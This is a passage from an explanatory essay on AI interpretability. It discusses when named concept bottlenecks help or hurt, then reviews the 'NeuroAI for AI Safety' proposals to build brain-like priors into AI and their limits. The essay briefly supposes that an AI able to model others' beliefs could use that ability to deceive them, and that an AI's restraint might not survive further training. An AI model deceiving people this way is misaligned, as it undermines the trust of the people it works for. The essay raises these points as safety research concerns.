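Human concepts may also be the wrong ones for the task. Someone designing an Othello network would probably have chosen "black" and "white" over the more useful "mine" and "yours". Networks that learn freely can find useful categories that nobody would have thought to list, and this is where Sutton's Bitter Lesson applies most strongly. Even a plausible assumption about the right concept can do harm. In the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues required that the model never count having knees as evidence against one of the types, although it was. Accuracy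 before corrections went up, because the model stopped relying on a detector that was no better than guessing. But correcting all the concepts then added only 1 or 2 points, compared with about 8 without the requirement.

Whether to build in explicit structure therefore depends on the task. If experts already agree on what should decide a case, as when an office checks that a form is complete, a bottleneck of named concepts with a written rule is easy to check and may be more accurate. Nobody has a list of what should decide a general-purpose language model's outputs, so many of its representations will be unnamed however its designers build it. Researchers will have to study those after the model is built. They should also test the named ones, because a misleading name may be worse than none if it stops people from checking.

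### Would brain-like priors make AI safer?

Some researchers want to build structure from the brain into AI systems to improve how they behave, as well as to make them easier to understand. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, argue that humans are the only known example of general intelligence and have several properties that a safe AI system would need. People usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, understand ambiguous requests, and cooperate. These abilities depend partly on how the brain is built. Evolution has strongly constrained human behaviour in ways that help people live in societies, so engineers who understood those constraints might be able to build them into machines.

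Zador is one of the paper's authors. If he is right about the genomic bottleneck, the constraints worth copying may be fairly compact.

The paper reviews several ways to go about this:

- copying the visual system's resistance to misleading images
- training AI systems partly on recordings of brain activity
- working out what the brain's own learning rewards and penalises
- training AI systems through a sequence of challenges modelled on evolution
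- simulating whole brains in detail

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that many of these proposals are at an early stage. They also raise the most obvious objection, that humans are not very safe. People fight wars, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate, and great intelligence doesn't make them good. A faithful copy of a brain would have these faults too. They therefore propose copying only the beneficial properties, such as robust perception and the ability to understand what others think and want.

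This answer requires knowing which parts of the brain produce which properties, and the paper says elsewhere that it is very hard to predict which features of the brain matter for safety. The properties may also be inseparable. For example, being able to work out what someone else believes helps with both cooperating with them and deceiving them.

Another difficulty is that human good behaviour is partly learned. The paper notes that even identical twins can lead very different lives. A machine with human-like priors but no human-like upbringing might not develop human-like restraint. Even if it did, restraint that is enough for a person among equals might not be enough for a system that can run thousands of copies of itself.

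Brain-like structure also wouldn't necessarily be easy to understand. Much of what evolution built into the brain is implicit in its wiring and learning rules, and neuroscientists are still trying to work out what it does. A machine given a reluctance to harm people in this form might behave better, but its engineers would have no unit labelled "reluctance" to inspect. They would have to test whether the reluctance was there and whether it survived further training, much as they do with any other network.
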